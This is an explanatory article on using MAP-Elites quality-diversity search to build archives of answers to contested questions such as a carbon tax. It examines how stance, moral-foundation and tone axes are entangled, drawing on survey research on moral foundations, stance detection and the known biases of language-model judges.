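# Correlated and infeasible combinations of stance, value and tone in archives of answers to contested questions

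## What is an archive of answers, and what does it mean for its axes to be entangled?

An archive of answers is a collection of written answers to one question, laid out as a grid. Each axis is a property used to sort the answers, and each cell is one combination of properties. A cell holds at most one answer, the best that a search program has found for that combination. The idea comes from quality-diversity search, which engineers used on robot designs before anyone used it on prose. This branch of optimisation looks for many good solutions that differ along chosen axes.

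A contested question is one on which informed people disagree partly because they weigh values differently. Answers to such a question can be sorted along three axes: the stance they take, the moral value they give as their main reason, and their tone. These axes are entangled, meaning that an answer's place on one predicts or restricts its place on another. People who favour a carbon tax tend to give different moral reasons from people who oppose it, so a program that tries to fill every combination will fill some easily, others with difficulty, and a few perhaps not at all. Nobody appears to have published an archive that combines all three axes. The evidence comes from survey research, persuasion experiments, studies of language models playing personas, and quality-diversity search on other kinds of text, and much of it applies to a carbon tax only by inference.

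### Why keep many answers?

Post-training, in which developers tune a language model with rewards or human preferences, tends to narrow the range of things the model writes. In *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), Qwen3-8B, a small open model, gave about 18 different answers when asked a hundred times to name a shade of blue, and 40 after extra training that rewarded variety. Such repetition does little harm when the question is about colors, but on a contested question it means that a hundred users all get one side's case or the same cautious middle position.

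Anyone training a model on such questions might therefore want to include a stock of acceptable answers, so that the model does not lose the rarer positions. *EliteReplay* (Moussa, Lee and Kumar, 2026) measured this kind of loss on database questions with two valid readings ("employees of a department" may mean current staff or everyone who ever worked there). With 128 attempts per question, the base model wrote correct queries for both readings on 37.0% of the questions before reward training. After training with the best of four rival methods, the figure was 14.2%. With the paper's own method, which keeps showing the model an archive of varied correct solutions during training, it was 27.0%. However, a computer can check a database query by running it, and no such check exists for an argument about tax.

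*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) separates two ratios. Let $H$ be the set of views that people actually support or regard as defensible, and $M$ the set of views the model produces. Then $|M \cap H|/|H|$ is the share of human views that the model produces, and $|M \cap H|/|M|$ is the share of the model's views that people support or regard as defensible. A model can raise the first ratio by producing more views of every kind, including unsupported ones, and only the second ratio will reveal the problem. Likewise, an archive's grid can be full and still contain unsupported views. The training method in *Forty Shades of Blue* guards against this by giving credit for variety only to answers that clear a quality threshold, which it sets from five samples of the original model.

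Another option is to write one answer that covers every view. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) takes this approach and scores a response by the share of opinion clusters it represents, over 60 questions. Covering many views is at least different from being bland. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) reports a finding by Poole-Dayan and colleagues that scores for covering several legitimate viewpoints fall somewhat as political neutrality rises. In an archive, the answers cover the range of views collectively, so each one can take a definite position.

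### The MAP-Elites loop

Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, set out the standard algorithm, MAP-Elites. The user supplies two functions. One, $f(x)$, gives the quality of a solution $x$. The other, $b(x)$, gives its position on each axis. For robots, $f$ might be speed and $b$ might be height and weight, and the program then looks for the fastest robot that is tall and light, the fastest that is tall and heavy, and so on. With answers in place of robots the loop runs like this:

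1. Start with a batch of answers and put each one in the cell where it belongs. Mouret and Clune start from random solutions; *DéjàQ* (2026), which evolves practice questions for a language model, starts from seed items.
2. Pick a filled cell at random and copy its answer.
3. Vary the copy.
4. Score the new answer for quality and measure it on every axis.
5. Go to the cell that those measurements give.
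6. If the cell is empty, store the answer. If another answer is there, replace it only if the new one scores higher.

Steps 2 to 6 repeat until the budget runs out or enough cells are full. Mouret and Clune see an advantage in searching all the cells together, because the best route to one cell may start from a solution in a distant cell.

The program cannot write directly into a chosen cell, because it determines an answer's cell only after generating the answer. Moussa and colleagues name a target approach when they ask their model for a new query, but they file the result under the approach it actually takes. Suppose an archive on the carbon tax holds a measured answer in favour that appeals to care, with a quality score of 8. The program copies it and requests a version that appeals to loyalty. The new text mentions the nation in its first sentence and human suffering in the next five,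 so the program classifies it under care. It scores only 7, so the program keeps the existing answer and the loyalty cell stays empty, which can happen hundreds of times in a search.

### Language models as writer, scorer and sorter

Quality-diversity search was not used for most writing because a story's mood is harder to measure than, say, a robot's height. That changed when *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (Bradley, Dai and colleagues, 2024; first circulated in 2023) used language models to vary, score and sort texts. To vary a text, the paper's program puts a few stored texts into a prompt and has a model continue with another of the same kind. To score a text, it asks a model a yes-or-no question about whether the text is good or on topic, and compares the log probabilities of the two replies. It sorts texts the same way, with labels such as "positive" and "negative". The model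 that scores and sorts is the judge model.

In one test by Bradley and colleagues, the program collected opinions on eating vegetables and plant-based foods and sorted them by sentiment, which is close to a stance axis. Equal steps in the judge's log probabilities did not match equal differences that a reader would notice, so the researchers made the cells narrower towards the two ends. Their method clearly beat every simpler one on the judge's scores. When people scored this test and two with short stories, its lead over plain sampling from a fixed set of examples shrank to 0.772 against 0.767.

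The poetry test uses a grid of five genres by five tones, with GPT-4 writing and judging the poems. After 200 rounds, the quality scores in the filled cells summed to 130, against 76 for 200 poems written without guidance. Some cells stayed empty, including some for limericks. When each request also named a random genre and tone, the evolutionary loop did about as well as requesting poems cell by cell, and better with an older GPT-4. If a model can write the kind of poem requested, it isn't obvious how much the evolutionary part adds, so it should be useful mainly in the cells where the model can't.

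*AlphaContext* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) runs nearly the same loop on scenarios for creativity tests. A language model edits a stored scenario by insertion, deletion or replacement, and another call scores the result for coherence, relevance and engagement. The program places the scenario on three axes: how far it reaches from daily life into public issues, how densely it uses evidence, and how many stakeholders' viewpoints it involves. A new scenario replaces the one already in its cell only if its average score is higher. Human raters and the language-model judge agreed closely on which of two scenarios was better. This supports the quality score but does not test the placement on the axes.

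*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (Reedi, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) is closer to argument, since it evolves debating strategies in seven categories, such as rationality and emotional appeal. But these categories form a single axis, each evolves separately, and the stored items are instructions for a debater. None of these systems requires a single text to match a given stance, value and tone at once.

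### Seventy-five cells for one question

Take the question "Should the government tax carbon emissions more heavily?"

Stance is the position an answer takes on that question, not the author's general politics. It has five levels here: strongly against, against, mixed, for, and strongly for. "Strongly" marks how much change the answer calls for. "For" means a modest rise in the rate, "strongly for" a steep rise, "against" no change, and "strongly against" cutting or scrapping the rate.

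Value emphasis is the moral value an answer gives as its main reason. Its levels are the five moral foundations listed by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues, who proposed that moral judgement draws on a few recurring concerns. Researchers call loyalty, authority and purity the binding foundations because they concern holding groups together. Each of the five can supply a reason for or against the tax.

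| Foundation | Concern | A reason for a heavier tax | A reason against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | Protecting people from suffering | Heatwaves kill the old and the sick | Dear fuel leaves poor households cold |
| Fairness | Just shares and fair dealing | Polluters should pay for their damage | Rural drivers pay for having no bus |
| Loyalty | Standing by one's group | Everyone carries a share for the country | Jobs go to rival countries |
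| Authority | Respect for legitimate order | The state gave its word in a treaty | Foreign bodies should not steer parliament |
| Purity | Keeping body, nature or the sacred undefiled | Smoke fouls the created world | A price lets money excuse the fouling |

Tone is the manner in which an answer puts its case. A tentative answer hedges and admits doubt, a measured one is firm without heat, and an indignant one treats something as an outrage. (These levels mix certainty with anger, so an answer that is both unsure and angry has no natural home.)

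Five stances, five foundations and three tones make 75 cells. An answer from a common cell, in favour, appealing to care, measured in tone, might run:

> Yes. Heatwaves and floods do the most harm to the old, the sick and people who can't afford to move. A higher tax makes the rest of us consider that harm when we buy fuel. Poorer households will feel the tax too, so the revenue should go to them first.

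Keep the stance and the tone, change care to loyalty, and the cell becomes an unusual one:

> Yes. We ask soldiers and volunteer firefighters to carry a share for the rest of us, and with this tax we ask the same of everyone who buys fuel. The less oil we import, the fewer favours we owe abroad. Mining towns will pay more at first, but they are our own people, and we should use the revenue to help them through it.

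The labels "common" and "unusual" are based on survey findings that link the binding foundations to conservative politics. The second answer is easy to understand, and nothing in it is odd.

### Belief, generator and judge

Entanglement can enter an archive in three places, and the empty cells look the same whichever it was.

The axes can be entangled because of what people believe. If few supporters of the tax think of it as a matter of loyalty, even a representative sample of human opinion will contain few answers that support the tax on grounds of loyalty, and so will the human writing used to train a model.

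The model that generates the answers also affects how they are distributed. *DEI* (2026), a paper on evolving computer programs, notes that every language model has its own distribution of outputs, and that a model tuned to follow instructions hedges where a code-completion model does not. A generator that hedged more on one side of the tax than on the other would correlate tone with stance, regardless of public opinion. These tendencies need not match the training data either. Moussa and colleagues found that reward training sometimes made a model settle on an approach it had rarely used before.

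The judge that labels the texts can also make an archive look entangled. If it labeled every mention of the nation as opposition to the tax, stance and value would appear correlated even if the texts were spread evenly over the grid. One check is to rewrite the loyalty answer above so that it argues against the tax for the same kind of reason, and see whether the value label changes. If it does, at least part of the correlation comes from the judge.

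Judges perform better on some axes than on others. For stance, *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) uses a judge to map free-text opinions to survey options, with an extra option for unusable text. The judge agreed with a human annotator on 74% of 200 cases, and on 81% of the 146 cases that both marked usable. The judge is instructed not to infer a stronger or more socially desirable answer than the text states, a sensible guard against this kind of leak.

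An answer's value emphasis can be defined as the value discussed in the largest share of its sentences. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) computes these shares for each response. Sorting by which values are mentioned would put one answer in several cells, because models in that paper's clinical cases usually discussed values on both sides before they recommended anything. For tone, *Lost Before Translation* (2026) has a judge choose a text's main emotion from a list of five and rate the intensity of each from 0 to 5. The anger rating might serve for indignation, but none of the five ratings would identify a tentative answer.

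Sometimes the judge isn't good enough. *Evolve to Inspire* (2025) tried the AI-feedback method on images and found the ratings too coarse and inconsistent to guide a search. Random error of this kind scatters answers into the wrong cells. Systematic error is worse here, because we can mistake it for a fact about opinion.

### Correlation and restriction

A correlation makes some combinations rarer. If one in fifty supporters' answers appeals to loyalty, fifty random draws from those answers will include one on average, and a directed search may need fewer. If a restriction rules a combination out, no number of draws will produce it.

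There is a standard way to put a number on entanglement. Mutual information, written $I$, measures how much an answer's place on one axis tells about its place on another; it is zero when the axes are independent. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Neuroevolution for Diverse LLM Generation*, use it to bound the number of distinct regions that two sets of axes cover jointly:

$$N_{\text{joint}} \ge \frac{N_1 N_2}{e^{I}}$$

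If all five stances in a grid are equally common, and so are all five foundations, the effective number of combinations is $25/e^{I}$, where $I$ is the mutual information between stance and foundation. The effective number is how many equally common combinations would give the same spread. It is 25 when $I = 0$ and about 15 when $I = 0.5$. At the maximum, $I = \ln 5 \approx 1.61$, it is 5, and each stance occurs with only one foundation, which no other stance shares.

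Guo and colleagues report that their axes for creative writing overlap little, scoring 0.11 on a version of the measure rescaled to run from 0 to 1. From this and similar results on code, they estimate the loss as a factor of only 1.08 to 1.12. Those factors result from putting the rescaled value into a formula that calls for the raw one, so the true loss may be larger. Their axes are also things like sentiment, formality and readability, so a low figure is weak evidence about stance and moral values.

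Mutual information also doesn't distinguish a correlation from a restriction. Two grids can have the same $I$ even if one has a few answers in every cell and the other has cells that no answer could occupy.

Some combinations are impossible, often because of how the axes are defined. Suppose "strongly for" meant "for, and certain of it", and "strongly against" were defined the same way. A tentative answer admits doubt, so it could not take either stance. With five foundations for each of the two stances, ten cells would be impossible to fill, leaving 65 in the grid. Under the definition above, "strongly" refers to the size of the change, so those ten cells can be filled with answers such as "I may well be wrong, but I suspect the rise has to be a steep one." They would still end up empty if the judge treated the word "steep" as a sign of certainty.

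## How closely do moral values track political stance?

A pro-tax appeal to loyalty is considered unusual because psychologists have found, in many surveys, that people's moral values correlate moderately with their politics. The correlation is too weak by itself to leave any combination of stance and value without examples. The surveys also measured people, not the arguments that an archive holds.

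### The four original studies

Graham, Haidt and Nosek (2009) proposed in *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Different Sets of Moral Foundations* that liberals (in the American sense, people on the left) base their morality mainly on care and fairness, while conservatives draw more evenly on all five foundations. They tested this in four ways.

In the first study, 1,613 visitors to a research website rated how relevant 15 considerations were to their judgments of right and wrong, for example whether someone was denied their rights. Conservatives rated care and fairness lower than liberals did, and loyalty, authority and purity higher. The pattern was much the same among Americans, Britons and a mixed group from elsewhere. In the second study, 2,212 people in the United States rated a similar list and also agreed or disagreed with moral statements, such as one about a soldier's duty to obey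 an order he disagrees with. In the third, 8,193 people said how much money they would want to do something distasteful, such as kicking a dog in the head (care) or renouncing their citizenship (loyalty).

The table shows how well political identity predicted each score in the second and third studies, after adjusting for age, gender, education and either income or religious attendance. Zero means political identity did not help predict the score, and a positive number means conservatives scored higher.

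| Foundation | Relevance ratings | Moral statements | Refusing money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | −0.27 | −0.32 | 0.06 |
| Fairness | −0.36 | −0.43 | 0.07 |
| Loyalty | 0.11 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Authority | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| Purity | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.11 |

The first two columns fit the theory. In the third, care and fairness run very slightly opposite to its prediction, and Graham and colleagues suspect that conservatives are more reluctant to break any moral rule for money. The loyalty row warrants the most caution because its figure goes from 0.11 to 0.67 when the question changes. Answers to the loyalty statements behind the 0.67 were also inconsistent with one another (0.24 on a scale where 1 is perfect consistency).

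On average, liberals still rated the binding foundations of loyalty, authority and purity above "never relevant", and people across the political spectrum rated care and fairness as very relevant. The biggest differences were between the two political extremes.

The fourth study is the only one that analyzed texts. Graham and colleagues collected 69 sermons from Unitarian churches, which are liberal, and 34 from Southern Baptist churches, which are conservative, and counted the words associated with each foundation. Loyalty words were more common in the liberal sermons (0.52% of words) than in the conservative ones (0.22%), the opposite of what was expected. Raters who did not know where a passage came from then read the most telling words in context, scoring 1 where the speaker supported the foundation and −1 where the speaker rejected it. On this measure, the conservative sermons scored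 higher on loyalty (0.44 against 0.26), because Unitarian preachers often used words like "group" and "individual" to argue against group loyalty.

A judge model that relied on vocabulary would make the same mistake as the word count. But the liberal score of 0.26 is above zero, so when the Unitarians used these words, they supported loyalty more often than they rejected it. Evidently some liberal texts do appeal to loyalty, at least in churches.

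### What happens when the studies are pooled

*Moral foundations and political orientation* (Kivikangas, Fernández-Castilla and colleagues, 2021) combines 605 estimates of the link between moral values and political stance, drawn from 89 samples covering 33,804 people. It also analyses data from another 192,870 people on YourMorals.org, the website on which much of the earlier work relied. The basic pattern held, but the link was weaker than the website data had suggested. *Do liberals and conservatives really have different moral foundations?* (Young, 2021) reports that effects in the YourMorals data were about twice as large as in the independent samples. This may be because people who seek out a website about morality and politics tend to be unusually interested in both.

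In an essay for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Kivikangas writes that liberals and conservatives differ less in their moral foundations when they are less invested in politics. Among uninvested Black and Hispanic Americans, the two groups did not differ. PsyPost, a psychology news site, describes an earlier study by Don Davis, Kenneth Rice and colleagues in which moral foundations theory also held up poorly among Black Americans. According to Young, conservative women cared roughly as much as liberal women, and the political difference in care came from men.

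How closely moral values track political stance also depends on the kind of conservatism. Kivikangas and colleagues found that loyalty, authority and purity go more with social conservatism than with economic conservatism. A carbon tax is at least partly an economic question, so these values may track opinion on it less closely than they track opinion on, say, marriage.

Most of the samples with a known origin came from the United States, so *Moral foundations, political identity and culture outside the USA* (Castilla-Estévez, 2026) pooled 46 studies covering 96,851 people in 91 other countries and territories. Correlations run from −1 to 1, and a positive one here means that people further to the right scored higher. The average correlations were −0.15 for care, −0.24 for fairness, 0.28 for loyalty, 0.39 for authority and 0.36 for purity, which Castilla-Estévez describes as quite similar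 to the values in Kivikangas and colleagues. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, which is about 15% for authority and politics and about 2% for care and politics.

The correlations behind these averages vary widely between studies. Based on the between-study variance that Castilla-Estévez reports, the correlation in a new population could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.6 for authority and from about −0.4 to 0.1 for care. Some of this variation is related to culture. Fairness is more strongly correlated with politics where people hold more individualistic values, and the link between purity and politics is weaker in more traditional countries. No measure of culture made a significant difference for care or loyalty.

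Some of the correlation between moral values and political stance comes from the questionnaire. In the models for purity, samples that used the standard 30-item questionnaire had correlations about 0.2 higher than samples that used another scale, and samples from YourMorals had correlations about 0.14 higher than the rest. The averages include both kinds of sample, so they are probably a little high. The two meta-analyses also disagree about whether the labels on the political scale matter. Kivikangas and colleagues found that care correlated more strongly with a left–right scale and purity more strongly with a liberal–conservative one, but Castilla-Estévez found no significant difference between the scales.

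Both meta-analyses rely on older questionnaires. In 2023, Mohammad Atari and colleagues published a revised one that splits fairness into equality (the same for everyone) and proportionality (rewards that match contribution). PsyPost's *Decoding morality across cultures* (2024) describes their tests. Among 1,410 people in the United States, India and Canada, scores on the new version correlated strongly with those on the old one, which is a reason to expect the political pattern to hold there too. Support for purity varied most between cultures and was higher outside the Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries where most psychologists find their volunteers.

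Splitting fairness into equality and proportionality could change which cells of a grid are common. The plan for a German study, *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) in Germany*, predicts that equality will go with the left and proportionality with the right. If so, the modest figure of −0.24 for fairness may be an average of two links with opposite signs. "Polluters should pay for their damage" is a proportionality argument for a policy that the left tends to favour. That answer falls in a common cell when the grid uses five foundations, but might fall in an unusual one when it uses six.

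### A person's politics, a stance and the reason in a text

The meta-analyses are about where people place themselves between left and right. Castilla-Estévez left out any study that measured foundations in texts or speeches, and Kivikangas and colleagues used only questionnaires. An archive needs information on what people think about one issue and which value a particular text appeals to, both of which are easily confused with left-right placement.

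Moral values usually correlate less strongly with a person's stance on a single issue than with their ideology. Suppose that right-wing identity correlates at 0.5 (an invented figure) with opposition to the carbon tax, and that valuing authority affects views of the tax only through that identity. The correlation between authority and opposition is then $0.39 \times 0.5$, or about 0.2. The second assumption may well be wrong. Someone who thinks of nature as sacred might support the tax regardless of party. Purity would then have its own link with the issue, possibly in the opposite direction from its link with ideology.

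The link between moral values and political stance is harder to quantify in texts than in people. People can rate every moral foundation highly on a questionnaire, but an answer in an archive has only one main reason, so the ranking of the foundations matters more than their ratings. PsyPost's *Researchers uncover different hierarchies of moral concern among liberals and conservatives* describes a Portuguese study that suggests liberals and conservatives differ both in which values they hold and in how they prioritise them when they conflict.

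*Moral trade‐offs reveal foundational representations that predict unique variance in political attitudes* compares the two ways of measuring in about 700 people, who filled in the standard questionnaire and also made forced choices between moral foundations. The correlation between fairness and conservatism was −0.30 with the questionnaire and −0.47 with forced choices, while the correlation for loyalty was 0.36 with the questionnaire and 0.22 with forced choices. In an archive of main reasons, political stance could therefore be more strongly correlated with fairness, and less strongly with loyalty, than the questionnaires suggest.

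The same study suggests why loyalty cells might contain few answers on both sides of a question. People rated care at 4.0 on average and loyalty at 2.7. If the scores are roughly normal, their spread implies that only about one person in ten rated loyalty above care, which has little to do with politics. If people gave their highest-rated value as their reason, loyalty would rarely be the main reason among opponents of the tax either, and a program could easily misclassify its rarity among supporters as entanglement. Comparing how often each side appeals to loyalty would guard against this error.

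The binding foundations (loyalty, authority and purity) also correlated with one another in the questionnaire scores, at between 0.60 and 0.70. Someone who gives a loyalty reason probably has authority reasons too, and may well put both in the same paragraph, which makes the judge model's choice of a single value less reliable.

People don't always give their own top value as their reason. A writer may choose a value likely to persuade the audience, and some experiments have required people to argue from the other side's values.

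### Do values cause politics, or the reverse?

Moral foundations theory has usually included the causal claim that people first have moral intuitions and then adopt the politics that suits them. In *Intuitive Ethics and Political Orientations*, Smith, Alford and colleagues reasoned that if this is right, foundations should, among other things, be fairly stable traits. They found instead that foundations were less stable over time than political attitudes and showed little sign of genetic influence.

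Hatemi, Crabtree and Smith (2019), in *Ideology Justifies Morality*, then tested whether values drive politics or the reverse, using surveys that returned to the same people. If values drive politics, people's earlier values should predict their later politics better than their earlier politics predicts their later values. The samples, according to Penn State's *Political affiliation may help drive and shape a person's morals*, were more than a thousand people from a national American election survey, more than 400 Australians, and several hundred Americans recruited online. Ideology predicted later moral foundations two or three times better than foundations predicted later ideology.

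An unreliable measure will look unstable and predict badly even if the trait behind it is stable, and some foundation scales are unreliable, as the loyalty statements in Graham and colleagues showed. Hatemi and colleagues considered whether this explained the earlier results and found no evidence that it did. The abstract of *Ideology Justifies Morality* reports "consistent evidence" that ideology predicts moral intuitions, but the researchers' summary for the journal's website claims only "some evidence" that it is the better predictor. Hatemi also points out that prediction does not prove causation. Something else, such as upbringing or a change of friends, could change people's politics first and their questionnaire answers a little later.

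The claim that values cause stance looks weaker than it did in 2009, and the reverse claim is plausible but unproven. The number of answers with each combination of value and stance would be the same either way, but the rare combinations would have different explanations. If people fit their morals to their politics, a supporter of the tax could start using loyalty language as soon as it became useful. Hatemi describes partisans doing something similar when they insist that an awkward act by their own party "really is fair". This habit puts the same value on both sides of a question and would tend to weaken the correlation between values and stance in texts. If values shape politics instead, a supporter who cares strongly about loyalty is rarer but still possible, and would presumably write a sincere answer.

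### What a correlation does to a grid

Take two traits that both follow the normal, bell-shaped distribution, and split each at its median. This gives four quadrants, two usual and two unusual. If the traits are independent, each quadrant holds a quarter of the people. With a positive correlation $\rho$, each of the unusual quadrants holds

$$\frac{1}{4} - \frac{\arcsin \rho}{2\pi}$$

of them. To see why, write the second trait as $Y = \rho X + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,Z$, where $Z$ is independent of the first trait, $X$. Plotted against each other, $X$ and $Z$ form a round cloud, so any wedge with its point at the centre contains a share of people equal to its angle divided by $2\pi$. The people with high $X$ and low $Y$ fill a wedge with an angle of $\pi/2 - \arcsin \rho$. Dividing by $2\pi$ gives the formula. (For a negative correlation, drop the minus sign and swap the usual and unusual quadrants.)

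A finer grid behaves differently. Cut each trait into five equal groups instead of two, and look at one of the unusual corners, where people are in the top fifth on one trait and the bottom fifth on the other:

| Correlation | Each unusual quadrant | Each unusual corner of a five-by-five grid |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 4% |
| 0.3 | 20.2% | 1.9% |
| 0.6 | 14.8% | 0.45% |
| 0.9 | 7.2% | under 0.01% |

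At a correlation of 0.3, the quadrant contains about a fifth fewer people than it would with no correlation, and the corner contains less than half as many. At 0.6, the corner contains just over a tenth as many.

The corners thin out faster than the quadrants because people in them must score further below what their first trait predicts for the second. At a correlation of 0.6, people in the top half on the first trait average about 0.5 standard deviations above the middle on the second. To be in the unusual quadrant, they only have to score below the middle, which is about 0.6 times the spread that remains after accounting for the first trait. People in the top fifth average about 0.84 standard deviations above the middle on the second trait. To be in the corner, they have to score at least 0.84 below the middle. That is about 2.1 times the remaining spread below their expected score, and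 few people score that low.

At the largest pooled correlation, 0.39 for authority, each unusual quadrant holds 18.7% of people and each unusual corner about 1.4%. About 14 in a thousand randomly chosen people would therefore be in both the left-most fifth and the top fifth on authority. If a search samples a thousand varied answers and finds none like theirs, public opinion alone probably doesn't explain the absence, unless people's choice of reasons is much more lopsided than their ratings. The next things to check would be the generator and the judge.

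The calculations are only a rough guide to the carbon-tax grid. Stance has ordered levels, so it could be treated as a normally distributed trait cut into five. Value emphasis has no order, and each answer is assigned one value rather than scored on all five. Tone divides each combination of stance and value further. If a combination made up 1.4% of answers, split evenly over three tones, each cell would hold less than 0.5% of answers. A sample of 200 would then typically contain one answer or none in each of those cells.

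Survey evidence also suggests that people often hold beliefs associated with the other political side. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, Liu, Diab and Fried (2024) looked at the Political Typology survey by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. Of the Americans who called themselves liberal or conservative, 44.5% held at least one of the ten beliefs most strongly associated with the other side. The paper is about how well language models can voice such people, and one of its examples of an unusual combination is a liberal who wants to spend more on the military.

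The figure counts anyone who crosses over on at least one of ten beliefs. If the crossings were independent and equally likely, a rate of 5.7% for each belief would produce it, since $1 - 0.943^{10}$ is about 0.445. If each of these people crossed over exactly once, the average rate per belief would be only 4.45%, and it would be higher if the same people tended to cross over on several beliefs. So nearly half of the people with a political label hold at least one belief that is unusual for their label, though any one such pairing may be fairly rare. These are also the ten beliefs that divide the two camps most, so more people should cross over on questions that divide them less.

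## How does tone become tied to stance and to values?

Surveys of moral values can't explain much about tone, because respondents tick boxes instead of writing answers. In written answers, tone can become tied to stance when whoever labels them confuses the two, for example by taking negative wording for opposition or confident wording for an extreme position. The tie between tone and values is partly real, because moral language often carries emotion.

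### Negative wording and opposition

The opinion-writing test in *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* used sentiment, positive or negative, to sort texts about plant-based food. That works tolerably for food, because someone who writes warmly about lentils is probably in favour of eating them. But few people love a tax. They support one because something else worries or angers them:

> Yes. These companies have poured their filth into our air for a century and never paid a penny for it. It's a disgrace, and the least we can do is make them pay.

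An opponent can be perfectly cheerful:

> No. Our towns are getting cleaner, our engineers are doing wonderful work, and I trust them to finish the job without a new tax.

A judge that sorted by sentiment would put each of these answers on the wrong side.

Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko (2016), in *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets*, measured how far tone and stance diverge. They collected 4,163 tweets about five targets, and at least eight crowd workers per tweet judged whether its writer was for or against the target. In a separate round some months later, at least five workers per tweet judged whether its language was positive or negative, without being shown the target.

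The researchers then tested how well sentiment alone predicts stance. They gave a program the human sentiment labels and let it convert them to stances using whichever mapping worked best for each target. The score is the average of the F1 scores for the "for" and "against" labels, where 100 is perfect. F1 combines the share of assigned labels that are correct with the share of true cases found. The percentages below are for the 2,914 training tweets, and the scores are for the 1,249 test tweets.

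| Target | For | Against | Positive language | Negative language | Score from sentiment | Score from always guessing the commoner stance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atheism | 17.9% | 59.3% | 60.4% | 35.1% | 65.8 | 42.1 |
| Climate change is a real concern | 53.7% | 3.8% | 31.7% | 49.6% | 34.3 | 42.1 |
| Feminist movement | 31.6% | 49.4% | 17.9% | 77.3% | 61.7 | 39.1 |
| Hillary Clinton | 17.1% | 57.0% | 32.1% | 64.0% | 62.2 | 36.8 |
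| Legalisation of abortion | 18.5% | 54.4% | 28.8% | 66.2% | 41.3 | 40.3 |

Most of the atheism tweets are positive and most are against atheism, presumably because believers write warmly about God. The program must have treated positive tweets as against atheism. If it had treated positive as in favor and negative as against, it could have scored at most about 52, given the share of each label in the test tweets. On climate change, the closest of the five topics to a carbon tax, predicting stance from sentiment did worse than always guessing the same stance, although there were so few opponents that the score depends on a handful of tweets.

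Aldayel and Magdy (2020), in *Stance Detection on Social Media*, analysed the same collection and found only a weak association between sentiment and stance (Cramér's V of 0.12, on a scale from 0 to 1). About 35% of the favourable tweets used positive language, compared with 32% of all tweets. But the measured association pools five targets, and positive language goes with opposition to atheism and with support for Clinton, so the two links partly cancel out. In an archive, which covers only one question, the link may be much stronger, and its direction has to be checked each time.

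Negative sentiment is also a much wider category than indignation. Mohammad and colleagues' definition included sadness, anxiety and mockery. A mournful answer in favour of the tax would count as negative, but its tone could be measured or even tentative.

### Strong positions and confident wording

If "strongly" refers to the writer's certainty rather than the size of the change, no answer can fill the tentative cells at the two ends of the stance axis ($2 \times 5 \times 1 = 10$). Answers can still fill the measured and indignant cells there, since a writer can be certain in either tone.

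The choice of definition also moves answers that were never tentative, such as the second one here:

| Answer | If strength means certainty | If strength means size |
|---|---|---|
| "Triple the rate, I think, though the estimates of the damage vary so much that I could be wrong." | For, tentative | Strongly for, tentative |
| "The rate must go up by a euro or two, and it's an outrage that anyone still denies it." | Strongly for, indignant | For, indignant |

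Under the size definition, an answer that never says how much the tax should change can't be placed. People who want drastic changes may also be surer of them. The ten cells would then still fill slowly, but a search can find answers for them even if such answers are rare.

Mutual information would barely reflect the ten cells that cannot be filled. If the 13 possible combinations of stance and tone are equally common, it is about 0.10, compared with a maximum of $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$ for three tones. Low mutual information between stance and tone is therefore no reason to think that every cell can be filled.

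A judge can make the same mistake even when the definition is sound. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) gives a grader model a left-wing and a right-wing reference text. The grader identifies the framing and word choices that slant each one, then places an answer between them on a five-point scale from "strongly left-wing" to "strongly right-wing". This is a reasonable way to catch slanted wording, which is the rubric's purpose. If it were used to measure stance, it would probably place an answer that defends tripling a tax in flat, qualified prose nearer the middle than one that defends a tiny rise with slogans.

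Tone can also be confused with stance in the middle of the stance axis. A mixed answer supports part of a proposal and opposes another part, for example by backing a higher tax on jet fuel but a lower one on heating. Its writer can be certain or furious about both parts. A judge that mistakes hedging for balance will label tentative supporters of the tax "mixed", which leaves the tentative "for" cells empty and makes the middle look crowded. Human labellers seldom see a truly neutral position. In the tweets, fewer than 1% of the labels were "neutral", and nearly all the other tweets in the "neither" group gave no clue to the writer's stance.

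### Emotion in moral language

According to moral foundations theory, a breach of each foundation evokes a characteristic emotion: compassion for care, anger for fairness, rage for loyalty, resentment for authority and disgust for purity. If these pairings were strict, the choice of value would largely determine the tone.

Landmann and Hess (2017), in *Testing moral foundation theory*, put them to the test with 195 visitors to an open day at a Berlin university. The visitors read short stories, each about a breach of one foundation, and rated how strongly they felt seven emotions, from 1 (not at all) to 6 (extremely). The averages for four of the emotions were:

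| Emotion | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 3.70 | 3.78 | 3.03 | 3.59 | 1.87 |
| Contempt | 3.25 | 3.30 | 2.71 | 2.26 | 2.67 |
| Compassion | 3.02 | 1.46 | 1.65 | 1.85 | 2.65 |
| Disgust | 1.61 | 1.48 | 1.36 | 1.20 | 3.07 |

Only disgust was linked solely to its predicted foundation, purity. Compassion was linked to purity as well as care, and anger was linked to every foundation except purity, though somewhat less to loyalty. An indignant answer should therefore fit fairly naturally with four of the five values. Outrage about purity may sound more like revulsion, so a judge that checks only for anger could leave the five indignant purity cells empty even when suitable answers exist.

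The purity result is shaky, though. The visitors leaned left and rated purity the least important foundation. *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology* describes research in which anger was more closely associated than disgust with condemning someone for kicking a pet dog, and also for eating one. *Bidirectional interplay of disgust and morality*, a meta-analysis by Salvo, Ottaviani and Mancini (2025), found that moral transgressions elicit disgust, with a medium average effect (0.55 standard deviations). *Moral foundation violation effects on felt emotions, perceptions of moral intensity* repeated Landmann and Hess's test in a different form. It found the predicted emotions only in part, and the pattern had little in common with the earlier one.

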